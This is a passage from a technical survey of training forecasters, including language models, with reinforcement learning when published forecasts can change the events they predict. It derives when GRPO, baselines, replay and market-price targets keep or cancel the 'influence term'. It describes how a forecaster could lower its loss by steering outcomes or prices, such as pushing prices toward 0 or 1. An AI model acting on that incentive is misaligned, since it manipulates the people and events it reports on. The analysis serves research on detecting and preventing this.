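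Those experiments used a logarithmic reward. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Brier reward too, on forecasts of real events. Under both rewards, the division made forecasts progressively worse calibrated and too extreme, while accuracy hardly changed. The paper also proves that, in a large group, the distorted update acts like an ordinary update towards a false probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. For a yes-or-no event with the Brier reward and closely clustered forecasts, the odds of this false probability are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 1/3 and the forecasts cluster there, the update moves them towards 20%. Once they reach 20%, it moves them towards 11%, and so on. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten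 the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues had already dropped the division. They say it shrinks the rare, large penalties that should teach a model not to be overconfident. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they subtracted the group mean but did not divide, the share was 7.9%. Removing the division also caused some answers to drift into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese, so the team added penalties for such text. According to Ye and colleagues, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains a forecaster on questions generated from news articles, also leaves out the division.

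Unmodified GRPO pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 even if nobody reads them. As with filtered fine-tuning, this drift is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has learned to influence events.

### What the training achieved

For their largest runs, Turtel and colleagues used about 100,000 questions. Of these, 10,000 came from Polymarket, and a program generated the rest. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions whose forecast dates fell after the last training question had resolved. A missing answer counted as a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

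| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax ensemble's lead over o1, a much larger model, is statistically significant. Some of that lead may come from combining seven forecasts, because a ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199 without an ensemble. The market price scored much better than every model. In a simulation, bets based on the ensemble's forecasts still earned $52 on $433 of stakes, almost entirely on questions where the market price was close to 50%.

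The headlines in that study were fixed in advance, so training could not improve the model's research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to do its own searches, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with cutoffs 7 to 90 days before resolution. For each question, the model could run up to three web searches, read pages and look up financial data, while filters blocked anything published after the cutoff. They trained it with GRPO, comparing eight attempts per question, in a single pass through the data.

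On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools. This difference is too small to rank the two models, and both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90% and hiding the price from the models. Training had clearer effects on calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and on the share of questions the model answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

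Ye and colleagues measured how much of the improvement comes from better research. Their agent forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, reading only news available by each date. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. (This score adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it is not comparable with the scores above.) They then had various models forecast using only the articles found by either the original or the trained agent. The trained agent's articles improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

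A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, and Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to avoid this noise by using market prices as targets. The thesis, posted as a preprint in June 2026, begins with a test on arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded according to its distance from the true answer, and another according to its distance from a random target of either 0 or 100, with the true answer as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time. The second was right about 65% of the time, no better than a model rewarded only for using the correct format.

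Levy then trained small Qwen models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, rewarding them for matching the current price. The smallest model's average cross-entropy against the price fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures measure agreement with the market, not accuracy about the events. A separate attempt to train on the outcomes of resolved questions failed, and the models ended up predicting 50% for everything.

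Levy attributes the failure to noisy outcomes at that small scale. In an October 2026 note, Levy also regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says it weakened the outcome-based results. But the division usually produces extreme forecasts, so it probably does not explain a model that always answers 50%.

### Could the forecasts have affected their own rewards?

Turtel and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all used training questions whose outcomes were on record before the model made its forecast. Turtel and colleagues call their training "strictly online", meaning that the model is trained on each question once, in chronological order, but the events had already happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also uses past events, taking its training questions from news up to April 2025. Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter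 model on about 10,000 historical questions, again with known outcomes.

On such questions the recorded outcome stays the same whatever the model forecasts, so the outcome response f is constant. Its slope f′(p) is zero, and so is the influence term f′(p)(1 − 2p). The policy gradient still measures how the loss varies with the forecast, but the loss depends only on the forecast's accuracy. Apart from distortions such as GRPO's division, the update pushes the model towards accurate forecasts, as regression would.

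The records may still reflect the influence of other people's forecasts. Polymarket prices were public while the events were pending, and one question in Turtel and colleagues' data is whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. A speaker who had seen the market could decide that outcome. A model trained on many such questions might learn how published forecasts affect events, which would help it predict those events. But training would not reward the model for choosing its own forecasts to exploit that effect.

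In Levy's market questions, by contrast, many of the events were still undecided, so a published forecast might have affected them. But the reward depended on a price recorded when the data were collected, which the model's later forecasts could not change. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using later market prices or a model's own later predictions as targets for unresolved questions. If people could see the original forecast, it might move a later price, and so could affect the reward before the event resolved.

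In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) remove outcomes from the reward. Another language model grades the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning against a rubric, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. The forecaster can therefore train on questions that haven't resolved yet, and it gains no reward from changing the outcome. On 126 Polymarket questions, its Brier score was 0.147, worse than the market's 0.134.

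*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest documented case to training on live outcomes. At 20:00 each day, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the following day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. An agent searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next day, the system retrieves the outcomes, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model with GRPO. It discards questions whose outcomes are not yet available, which made up about 36% of the total over five days of observation. Three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training.

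These forecasts were made before the events resolved, so they could have influenced the outcomes. But Han and colleagues describe only storing the forecasts and mention no release to people who might act on them. The agents' web searches were the only activity they describe that reached the outside world before the events resolved, and those searches are unlikely to have changed many outcomes.

Some work on delayed feedback explicitly assumes that forecasts do not influence outcomes. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026), which studies a forecaster of numerical time series, assumes that the choice of forecast does not affect the target, so one observed outcome can be used to score every stored alternative. Ye and colleagues likewise assume in their proof about GRPO that the forecasts are independent of the outcome given the evidence. Both assumptions are reasonable for replayed events and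 for forecasts that nobody sees, but they can fail once people read a forecast and act on it.

A limited search of research preprints found no system trained on the outcomes of its own public forecasts. Companies may run such training without publishing it, but the published results on reward-trained forecasters come from settings where the influence term was zero or, for *FutureWorld*, very probably negligible.

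## When live training keeps, weakens or cancels the influence term

When a forecaster's published forecasts can affect the events it is trained on, the developer must decide how many forecasts to sample, which to publish and what to compare each one with. A training update includes a forecast's influence only to the extent that the forecast it reinforces is the one that affected the outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that training reports identify which actions receive credit. For a forecaster with influence, a report would also need to identify which forecast people saw.

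The derivations in this section are original, except for results credited to named papers. They assume Brier loss, forecasts drawn independently from one policy, and people whose response depends only on the released forecast and doesn't change during training. Unless stated otherwise, the outcome response is linear, the policy is a narrow bell curve with mean μ, and gradients are with respect to μ. The numbers come from the worked example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, at a mean forecast of 1/3. There the direct term is zero and the influence term is 0.133, so any nonzero average update comes from influence.

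### One forecast per question

If the forecaster samples one forecast, the developer publishes it, and the training program scores it on the outcome that follows, the average update contains the whole influence term. This is the REINFORCE update derived earlier. It needs a baseline that does not depend on the outcome, such as a running average of losses on earlier questions.

When a model forecasts the same event repeatedly, the influence term also depends on which losses count towards each forecast's score. Ye and colleagues forecast each event on several dates and give each forecast only its own score. Suppose a developer published such forecasts, and only the first could affect the event. Separate scoring would count the first forecast's effect on its own loss, while summing the losses across dates would also count its effect on the losses of later forecasts. With two forecasts of 1/3,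 summing would double the influence term for the first, from 0.133 to 0.267.

### Several forecasts, one of them published

Most language-model forecasters are trained on several answers to each question, but a public question usually has only one published forecast and one outcome. Suppose the model samples G forecasts, the developer publishes one at random, and the training program scores all G on the outcome that follows. The baseline is again independent of that outcome.

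Each sample has a 1/G chance of being the released forecast. If it is, its expected loss includes its effect on the event, and its average gradient is the direct term plus the influence term. Otherwise another forecast determined the probability of the event, and only the direct term remains. The average update is therefore

(1/G)(direct + influence) + (1 − 1/G)(direct) = direct + influence/G.

With G = 8, the influence part at 1/3 is 0.133/8 = 0.017. Publishing the average of the G forecasts also divides the influence part by G, because a change in one sample then moves the published number by only 1/G as much.

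Even a weakened influence term makes the final forecast inaccurate. The average update is zero at a mean forecast of 0.25 for G = 2, 0.30 for G = 4 and 0.318 for G = 8, compared with the stable forecast of 1/3. With G = 8, the event happens 32.7% of the time, so the forecast is about 0.9 percentage points too low.

Treutlein and Hudson derive the same error for a simplified prediction market, where the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. For a trader with weight w who reports p under Brier loss, they find that the gap between the event's probability and the report is w f′(1 − 2p)/2, with f′ evaluated at the market forecast. Setting w to 1/8 reproduces the 0.9 points. A sample in a group of eight has the same incentive as a trader who supplies an eighth of the market's capital.

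### Subtracting the group's mean loss

GRPO uses the group's mean loss as its baseline, which is harmless if the outcome does not depend on the forecasts but changes the result if it does. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves that a baseline may even use later outside events without biasing the gradient, as long as those events are independent of the action given what the model observed. Ye and colleagues' proof about GRPO makes a similar assumption. A released forecast violates this assumption because it changes the outcome, which changes every loss in the group and therefore the baseline.

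Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general result for rewards that depend on the whole group. Subtracting the group mean makes the average update count a response's effect on its own reward with weight 1 and its total effect on the other responses' rewards with weight −1/(G − 1). They had in mind rewards for diversity, where one answer's reward depends on how much it differs from the others. A shared outcome links the forecasts' losses in a similar way, so the result can be applied to influence:

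- The sample's effect on its own loss, through the outcome, contributes f′(1 − 2μ)/G.
- Its effect on the other G − 1 losses adds up to (G − 1)f′(1 − 2μ)/G.
- Multiplied by −1/(G − 1), the effect on the others becomes −f′(1 − 2μ)/G.

The two contributions cancel. What remains is (G − 1)/G times the direct term, which is zero at 1/3.

The two-report example confirms this. With G = 2, the group produces an update only if it contains one report of 0.233 and one of 0.433. The event happens 29.3% of the time if the developer publishes the lower report and 37.3% of the time if the developer publishes the higher one. In both cases, the published report's loss is smaller than the other's by 0.016 on average. The developer publishes each report equally often, so neither gains overall.

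The choice of baseline can therefore matter even if it makes no difference on events that forecasts can't affect. Bereket and Leskovec trained well-calibrated models both with PPO, which learns a baseline from the prompt and the text so far, and with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other samples. In their gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.038 with PPO and 0.040 with RLOO. If one forecast in each group of G could affect the outcome, PPO's baseline would leave 1/G of the influence term, while RLOO's would cancel it.

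A comparison with any unpublished forecast has a similar effect, even when the model samples only one forecast to publish. Suppose the baseline is the loss of a reference forecast r on the same outcome. The influence part of the update is then

f′(1 − 2μ) − f′(1 − 2r) = 2f′(r − μ),

which is zero when the average forecast matches the reference. The greedy answer in Li and colleagues' ReMax is such a reference if only the sampled answer is published. This also contradicts a remark by Treutlein and Hudson, who write that subtracting another trader's score makes no difference to their market game. It does make a difference when a trader can move the outcome, because the trader's forecast then changes the score being subtracted.

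### Where the cancellation is incomplete

The cancellation depends on a linear response and on changing the mean forecast without changing the spread. For any response and any policy, the average update with the group-mean baseline is

(1 − 1/G) × [direct term − (2/G) ∇Cov(p, f(p))],

where Cov(p, f(p)) is the covariance between the sampled forecast and the probability of the event after its release. The direct term here holds the average event probability fixed. With a linear response the covariance is the slope times the variance of the forecasts, so shifting the mean alone leaves it unchanged. In the worked example with G = 8, the leftover term only makes the policy narrow about 10% more slowly.

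When the response is curved, a small push on the mean also remains. In the bank-run example, near the accurate forecast of 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and G = 8, this push is about −0.0009, compared with 0.04 when the baseline does not depend on the outcome. A language model's parameters usually change the mean and the spread together, so exact cancellation is unlikely.

The logarithmic score behaves much the same way. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model with this score, sampling four forecasts per event and subtracting the group's mean reward. If a developer published one of the four at random, about 0.002 of influence would remain in the worked example with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the group mean were not subtracted, 0.069 would remain.

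The cancellation also applies to influence through published reasoning. In the earlier example of plain and reassuring texts, training on a single published answer favors the reassuring one. With the group-mean baseline, neither text has an advantage when both are equally common and each comes with its accurate forecast. In groups of more than two answers, training then favors whichever answer becomes more common, because the event's average frequency is closer to that answer's forecast. The model can still end up always giving the reassuring answer, but this depends on the model's starting point and chance rather than on that answer's lower loss.

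Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not restore the influence term in the linear case, but it still pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, as it does on ordinary events. In the worked example, it pushes every forecast that starts below 0.75 towards 0. The performatively optimal forecast is also 0, so one could not tell from the final forecast alone whether the division or the influence term produced it.

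Gao and colleagues tested their theory by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of answers to opinion surveys. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model converged on the most common answer, as the theory predicted. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, which credits each response for its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. The experiments support the general result but did not involve forecasts that change events.

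Team-GRPO's form of credit would restore the full influence term, f′(1 − 2μ). If every sample were credited with its group's total loss, its effects on its own loss and on the other samples' losses would add up to that term. A developer who adopted this method to keep forecasts diverse would also reward the model for influencing outcomes.

### A separate outcome for each forecast

The influence term is complete again if each sampled forecast has its own outcome. A hospital might give different forecasts for similar patients and record whether each patient is readmitted. A developer could also run a separate simulation for each forecast, if the simulated people react to the forecasts as real people would.

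The other forecasts' losses are then independent of the forecast being scored, so their average is an ordinary baseline. With RLOO, the influence part at 1/3 is the full 0.133. With GRPO, the group mean scales the whole update by 7/8 when G = 8, so the influence part is 0.117. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the update less here, because a large group contains both outcomes and its standard deviation hardly depends on any single forecast's outcome. It can still distort the update in small groups.

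The influence term can still cancel when each forecast is shown to a different person, if those people share an outcome. In the example of drivers leaving a concert, a navigation system could give each driver a different forecast of congestion on the same road. If congestion depends on the average of the G forecasts, each forecast has only 1/G of the total influence, and subtracting the group's mean loss cancels that influence.

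### Replaying forecasts and re-scoring outcomes

Outcomes may arrive long after the forecasts, by which time training on other questions may have changed the policy. A training program can correct for this with importance weights. It multiplies each logged forecast's contribution by π(p)/π_old(p), the forecast's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The average is then

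E over π_old of [π(p)/π_old(p)] (p − Y)² ∇ log π(p) = E over π of (p − Y)² ∇ log π(p).

Replaying logged forecasts keeps the influence term only if each Y is the outcome that followed the logged forecast p, because the data then still show how the event responded to different forecasts. Suppose a log contains the two reports in equal numbers and the current policy chooses the lower one 80% of the time. The lower report gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the higher one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average update is −0.0043, the same as if the current policy had made and published new forecasts. The match also requires that people still respond as they did when the log was made, and that the old policy had some chance of making every forecast the current one might make.

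Replaying stored forecasts does not add an influence term that the original setup lacked. *FutureWorld* stores four forecasts for each question. If Han and colleagues published one of the four at random, all four would still be scored against the same outcome, and subtracting GRPO's group mean would still cancel most of the influence term.

Practical implementations only approximate these weights. The GRPO formula that Turtel and colleagues use applies a ratio to each token rather than to the whole answer, and it uses clipping to limit the effect of ratios more than 20% away from 1. Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic bias from clipping, even with ten updates per batch, though their forecasts could not affect the outcomes. Gao and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, clipped training stops changing a policy on average only where the unclipped update is zero. Their proof covers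 any way of weighting responses, including weights that contain influence.

A training program can instead draw new forecasts for an old question and score them on the recorded outcome. The influence term then disappears, even if the original forecast was public, because the new forecasts come too late to affect the event. In the worked example, publishing a forecast of 0.5 gives the event a probability of 0.4, so training moves the new forecasts towards 0.4. Publishing 0.4 for the next such question would lower the event's probability to 0.36. Repeating this cycle leads to the stable forecast of 1/3, as with the refitting described earlier.

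Re-scoring old questions many times may remove the influence term but teach the model to memorize what happened. Turtel and colleagues use each question only once because repeated exposure to known outcomes caused severe overfitting.

### Market prices as targets

Before an event resolves, a forecaster can be trained on a market price instead of the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes this as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, because prices are available more often but can be distorted by thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If the training program records the price after traders have seen the forecast, the target depends on the forecast, unlike the prices that Levy collected in advance.

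Suppose the price after forecast p is m(p). Under squared error, (p − m(p))², the influence term is −2(p − m(p))m′(p). This term favours moving the price towards the forecast and is zero when the two agree. Levy's most successful setup used cross-entropy instead, which gives an influence term of m′(p) log((1 − p)/p). When the forecast and price are both 1/3 and m′(p) = 0.4, this term is 0.277. Cross-entropy loss is positive even when the forecast matches the price, and it is smallest when the price is near 0 or 1. A forecaster trained this way would therefore lower its loss by pushing the price towards 0 or 1.

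*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using outcomes and prices together, for example by penalizing the KL divergence between the model's forecast and the market's. KL divergence is zero when the forecast matches the price, so the penalty's influence term vanishes there too. The outcome part of the reward would still have an influence term, as described above. These formulas also assume that the forecast determines the price exactly. If the price also fluctuates, squared error can reward forecasts that make it less volatile.

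### The arrangements compared

The last column gives the influence part of the average update when the mean forecast is 1/3, with G = 8 where several forecasts share a question. We assume m(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p in the price rows.

| What the training program scores | Influence term in the average update | Value at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| One published forecast on its own outcome | Complete | 0.133 |
| G forecasts on one outcome, one published at random, baseline independent of the outcome | 1/G of the term | 0.017 |
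| The same, with the group's mean loss as baseline | Cancels for a linear response if the spread is unchanged; otherwise a small remainder | 0 |
| G published forecasts, each on its own outcome | Complete; GRPO's group mean scales the whole update by (G − 1)/G | 0.133 (GRPO: 0.117) |
| Logged published forecasts on their own outcomes, with importance weights | Complete | 0.133 |
| New forecasts on an old outcome | None | 0 |
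| One published forecast against a later market price, squared error | Present unless forecast and price agree | 0 |
| One published forecast against a later market price, cross-entropy | Present even when forecast and price agree, except at 1/2 | 0.277 |

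## Methods that estimate the influence term explicitly

REINFORCE captures a forecast's influence without a model of how people respond, but only if the forecaster varies its output at random. Many deployed models are deterministic, such as a credit-scoring model that gives the same applicant the same score every time. A single deployment of such a model supplies data only for the direct term, so the developer has to estimate the influence term by comparing deployments and making assumptions about how people respond.

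### Performative gradient descent

Izzo and colleagues estimate the influence term with a six-step algorithm called performative gradient descent (PerfGD). They assume that the data follow a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a fixed variance, and that deploying a different model changes only the family's parameters w, which in this example is the mean. The density of the data is then g(z; w(θ)), where the developer knows the formula g but not the function w(θ).

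1. For the first H deployments, the developer updates the model with the direct term alone, which is called repeated gradient descent. Each deployment adds a pair to the history: the model's parameters θ and an estimate of w.
2. The developer then deploys the current model, collects a sample and estimates w from it. For normal data this estimate is the sample mean.
3. Averaging ∇ℓ over the sample gives the direct term.
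4. The developer compares the current θ and w with those of the last H deployments and fits the slope dw/dθ that best accounts for the differences.
5. Combining this slope with the known formula g gives the influence term, E[ℓ(z; θ) (dw/dθ)ᵀ ∇ log g(z; w)], where the gradient is with respect to w.
6. The developer adds the two terms, takes a gradient step and returns to step 2.

The history length H must be at least the number of model parameters, because a slope fitted to a shorter history could follow the noise in the estimates.

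The formula in step 5 is a score-function estimator, and Izzo and colleagues compare it to REINFORCE. REINFORCE uses the score of the forecaster's policy, which the training program can compute exactly because it drew the forecast from that policy. The formula in step 5 uses the score of the data distribution instead, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of loan applicants. The developer has to model that distribution and estimate how it moves, and a mistake in either biases the gradient.

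For a single yes-or-no event, the family of distributions is known, because the probability f(p) determines the whole distribution. The score with respect to that probability is (Y − f(p)) / (f(p)(1 − f(p))). Multiplying it by the Brier loss and the slope f′(p), and averaging over outcomes, gives f′(p)(1 − 2p), the influence term derived earlier. PerfGD therefore needs only the event's frequency after each forecast and the slope of that frequency between forecasts.

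In the worked example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, a first update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.48. The event's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.392, and dividing the change in probability by the change in the forecast gives the correct slope of 0.4. With real outcomes, however, the developer sees frequencies instead of probabilities, and the two forecasts are so close that sampling error obscures the change in probability. Estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 120,000 outcomes at each forecast, compared with about 1,200 at each if the forecasts were 0.4 and 0.6.

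### Where repeated gradient descent settles

Izzo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two gradients with a model that has one parameter θ between −1 and 1. The loss is zθ, and z follows a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀ and variance σ². The performative risk is

PR(θ) = a₁θ² + a₀θ.

The direct term is the average of z, which is a₁θ + a₀, and the influence term is a₁θ. For positive a₁, the optimum is θ = −a₀/2a₁, where the full gradient 2a₁θ + a₀ is zero. Repeated gradient descent can settle only where the direct term is zero, at θ = −a₀/a₁, which is twice as far from zero as the optimum. The performative risk there is zero, the same as at θ = 0.

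With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, for example, repeated gradient descent starting from 0 passes the optimum of −0.25 and stops at −0.5. Refitting the model completely after each deployment also fails, because the model alternates between the extremes θ = 1 and θ = −1. After θ = 1 the average of z is 1.5, so the best fit is θ = −1. After θ = −1 the average is −0.5, so the best fit is θ = 1.

PerfGD recovers the missing term from the history of sample means. The means change by a₁ for each unit of θ, so dw/dθ = a₁. The score of a normal distribution with respect to its mean is (z − mean)/σ², so the missing term is the average of zθ · a₁(z − mean)/σ², which equals a₁θ.

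The same mathematics applies to a shop setting its prices, where θ is the price of a good, z is the demand for it, and the loss −zθ is negative revenue. The direct term always pushes the price up as long as anyone is buying, and the influence term accounts for the customers who leave as a result. In a simulation with five goods, PerfGD followed repeated gradient descent for the first few updates, then reversed direction and approached the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated spam filter, where spammers adapted their messages to the filter, PerfGD's loss was about 9% lower than that of repeated gradient descent. In a simulated linear regression, PerfGD's loss was less than a tenth of that of repeated gradient descent. Izzo and colleagues generated all the data themselves, from distribution families that matched the algorithm's assumptions.

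### What the convergence proof assumes

The main proof covers a much simpler case than these simulations: a model with one parameter, normal data with a fixed variance, and a slope estimated from a single previous deployment. It also assumes that

- the mean of the data is a smooth function of θ, with bounded first and second derivatives
- each estimate of the mean is within some distance δ of the truth
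- the loss is bounded
- the estimated gradient has an upper limit and stays above a positive lower limit until the algorithm stops
- the true gradient is bounded and changes gradually
- the performative risk is convex.

The paper's example does not meet these conditions, because zθ has no upper bound when z is normal. The example's performative risk is simple enough that the algorithm still works.

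The lower limit on the gradient keeps successive deployments apart. PerfGD divides the change in the estimated mean by the change in θ, so the same estimation error produces a larger error in the slope as the steps shrink. Larger steps reduce this error, but a straight line then approximates a curved response less accurately. Izzo and colleagues choose the step size to balance the two errors and prove that the method converges to a point where the gradient is of the order of δ^(1/5). Ignoring constants, making the estimates of the mean 100 times more precise reduces the final gradient only by a factor of about 2.5. A longer history averages out random errors in the means, but it also includes older deployments, where the slope may have been different.

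A gradient method may stop at a local optimum if the performative risk is not convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a general condition for convexity. For Brier loss and a linear outcome response with slope f′, the condition guarantees convexity if the slope is at most 1/2 in size. Direct calculation gives the same limit for positive slopes, since the second derivative of the performative risk is 2 − 4f′, which is negative when f′ exceeds 1/2.

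This threshold is half the one for repeated refitting, which converges for slopes up to 1. For slopes between 1/2 and 1, refitting can converge to the worst possible forecast. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the stable forecast is 1/2, and its expected loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.2.

PerfGD can miss the influence term entirely if the developer assumes the wrong family of distributions. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, deploying a model changes the spread of the data but not their mean. Suppose z has mean c and standard deviation θ, both positive, and the loss is (z − θ)²/2. The optimum is θ = c/2, because a smaller θ makes the data less variable. If the developer assumes a fixed variance, PerfGD estimates an influence term of zero, because the mean never changes. It then settles at the stable point θ = c, where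 the expected loss is twice the minimum. Collecting more data would not help, since the estimate of the mean is already correct.

### Tracking how each data point moves

The score-function estimator requires a formula for the density of the data. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, model how each data point moves instead. They write a data point as z = φ(u; θ), where u comes from a fixed distribution that the model cannot affect and φ describes the change that deployment causes. Differentiating the loss through this formula gives the influence term

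E[(∂φ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ)],

where ∇ℓ is now the gradient with respect to the data point. This is the *reparameterization* estimator: the slope of the loss in z, multiplied by how far z moves when θ changes. In the simplest case deployment shifts every point by the same amount Π(θ), and the developer needs to know only the derivative of Π. The distribution of u can have any shape.

In the example with loss zθ, each data point is a₁θ + a₀ plus random noise. A small increase in θ moves every point by a₁ times that increase, and each unit of movement changes the loss by θ. Every data point therefore gives the same influence term, a₁θ. The score-function estimator has the same average but varies from point to point. Even with the best baseline, the standard deviation of one point's contribution is about 1.4 times the influence term.

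The variance gap between the score-function and reparameterization estimators widens as the dimension of the data grows. Cyffers and colleagues compare the two for squared-error loss and normal data whose mean shifts linearly with θ. By their formulas, at a point where the data's mean equals the model's parameters, the score-function estimator has 42 times the variance of the reparameterization estimator in 10 dimensions and about 2,650 times in 100 dimensions. With the best baseline, these ratios fall to 6 and 51.

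Both estimators need the slope of the shift. When it is unknown, Cyffers and colleagues learn it during training. They start with an estimate of zero, so the first updates contain only the direct term. After each deployment, they refit the shift to all the data so far by ridge regression, which penalizes large slopes. They have no convergence guarantee for this version, but in their simulations it performed about as well as the version given the true shift. In seven dimensions, the score-function method became too unstable to learn when the data had little spread.

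A wrong shift model causes the same kind of error as a wrong distribution family in PerfGD. For example, if deployment changes only the spread of the data but the developer models a shift in the mean, the estimated shift and the influence term are both zero.

Yes-or-no events pose a separate difficulty, because an outcome of 0 cannot move slightly towards 1. Like the regression update, differentiating through individual outcomes therefore misses the influence term. Cyffers and colleagues avoid this problem in classification by assuming that deployment changes people's features but not their labels. A forecaster of continuous quantities could use the estimator directly. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election's winning margin, where predicting a large margin in either direction may keep voters at home and shift the result.

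### Fitting the whole response first

PerfGD estimates the slope near the current model and updates the estimate during training. A *plug-in* method first fits the whole distribution map, then uses it to search for the best model without further deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues group this approach with reparameterization, as methods that optimize a model of the performative mechanism.

Miller and colleagues' version, a two-stage method, assumes that deployment shifts the data by a linear function of the model's parameters. In the first stage, the developer deploys models with randomly chosen parameters and fits the shift by least squares. The developer also deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect unshifted data. In the second stage, the developer adds the fitted shift to these unshifted data to simulate the data any given model would produce, and chooses the model with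 the lowest simulated loss.

If the linear assumption is right, the two-stage method can come within Δ of the lowest performative risk using a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters. Methods that use only measured losses need about d²/Δ². Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method on a simulated credit market where applicants changed their features to look safer. It converged after a few thousand samples, while a method that used only measured losses had not fully converged after a million.

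*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) proves that, even when the assumed form is wrong, the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The statistical error comes from limited data and, for many common models, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk calculated from the best fit that the assumed form allows. Collecting more data does not reduce the misspecification error.

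Their example is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast θ as 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², while the forecaster assumes 0.5 + βθ. If the exploratory forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fitted slope approaches β = μ + 0.75η. With μ = η = 0.1, the plug-in forecast is 0.635 and the true optimum is 0.634, so ignoring the quadratic term shifts the forecast by only about 0.001.

Fitting a straight line to the bank-run response leads to a worse choice. Suppose the newspaper tries forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fits a line to the results. With unlimited data, the fit is −0.019 + 1.015p. At a forecast of 0, the line gives a slightly negative probability, which the newspaper rounds up to zero. The estimated loss at that forecast is then zero, so the newspaper prints 0. But runs happen 8.1% of the time after that forecast, so its expected loss is 0.081, compared with 0.054 for a forecast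 of 1.

The excess loss of 0.027 is well within Lin and Zrnic's bound, which allows 0.16 here. But the newspaper has chosen the wrong end of the scale, and more data would only make it more certain of that choice. A cubic curve would fit this response exactly and lead to the right forecast, given enough data to estimate its four coefficients. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds the distance between the plug-in choice and the true optimum, provided that the true or the fitted performative risk is strongly convex. Neither risk is strongly convex in the bank-run example, so that bound does not apply.

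Lin and Zrnic's simulations show the same trade-off. When they added a quadratic effect to data that the plug-in method modelled as linear, its excess loss fell quickly and then levelled off above zero, at a value that depended on the size of the effect. PerfGD and a method based on measured losses improved slowly. In another simulation, people changed their features to get better predictions, and Lin and Zrnic assumed the wrong cost for those changes. The plug-in method's excess loss again levelled off above zero. PerfGD could not run because the data had no density.

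### Perturbing the model on purpose

PerfGD estimates the slope only from the deployments that training happens to produce. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that chooses deployments to measure the slope. At each update, the developer deploys the current model and then two more versions for each of its n parameters, one with that parameter raised by a small amount δ and one with it lowered by δ. This takes 2n + 1 batches of data. The difference between the two versions' estimates of w, divided by 2δ, gives the slope for that parameter. The rest of the calculation follows PerfGD, except that the new method subtracts a baseline in the influence term and calculates both terms from the fitted distribution.

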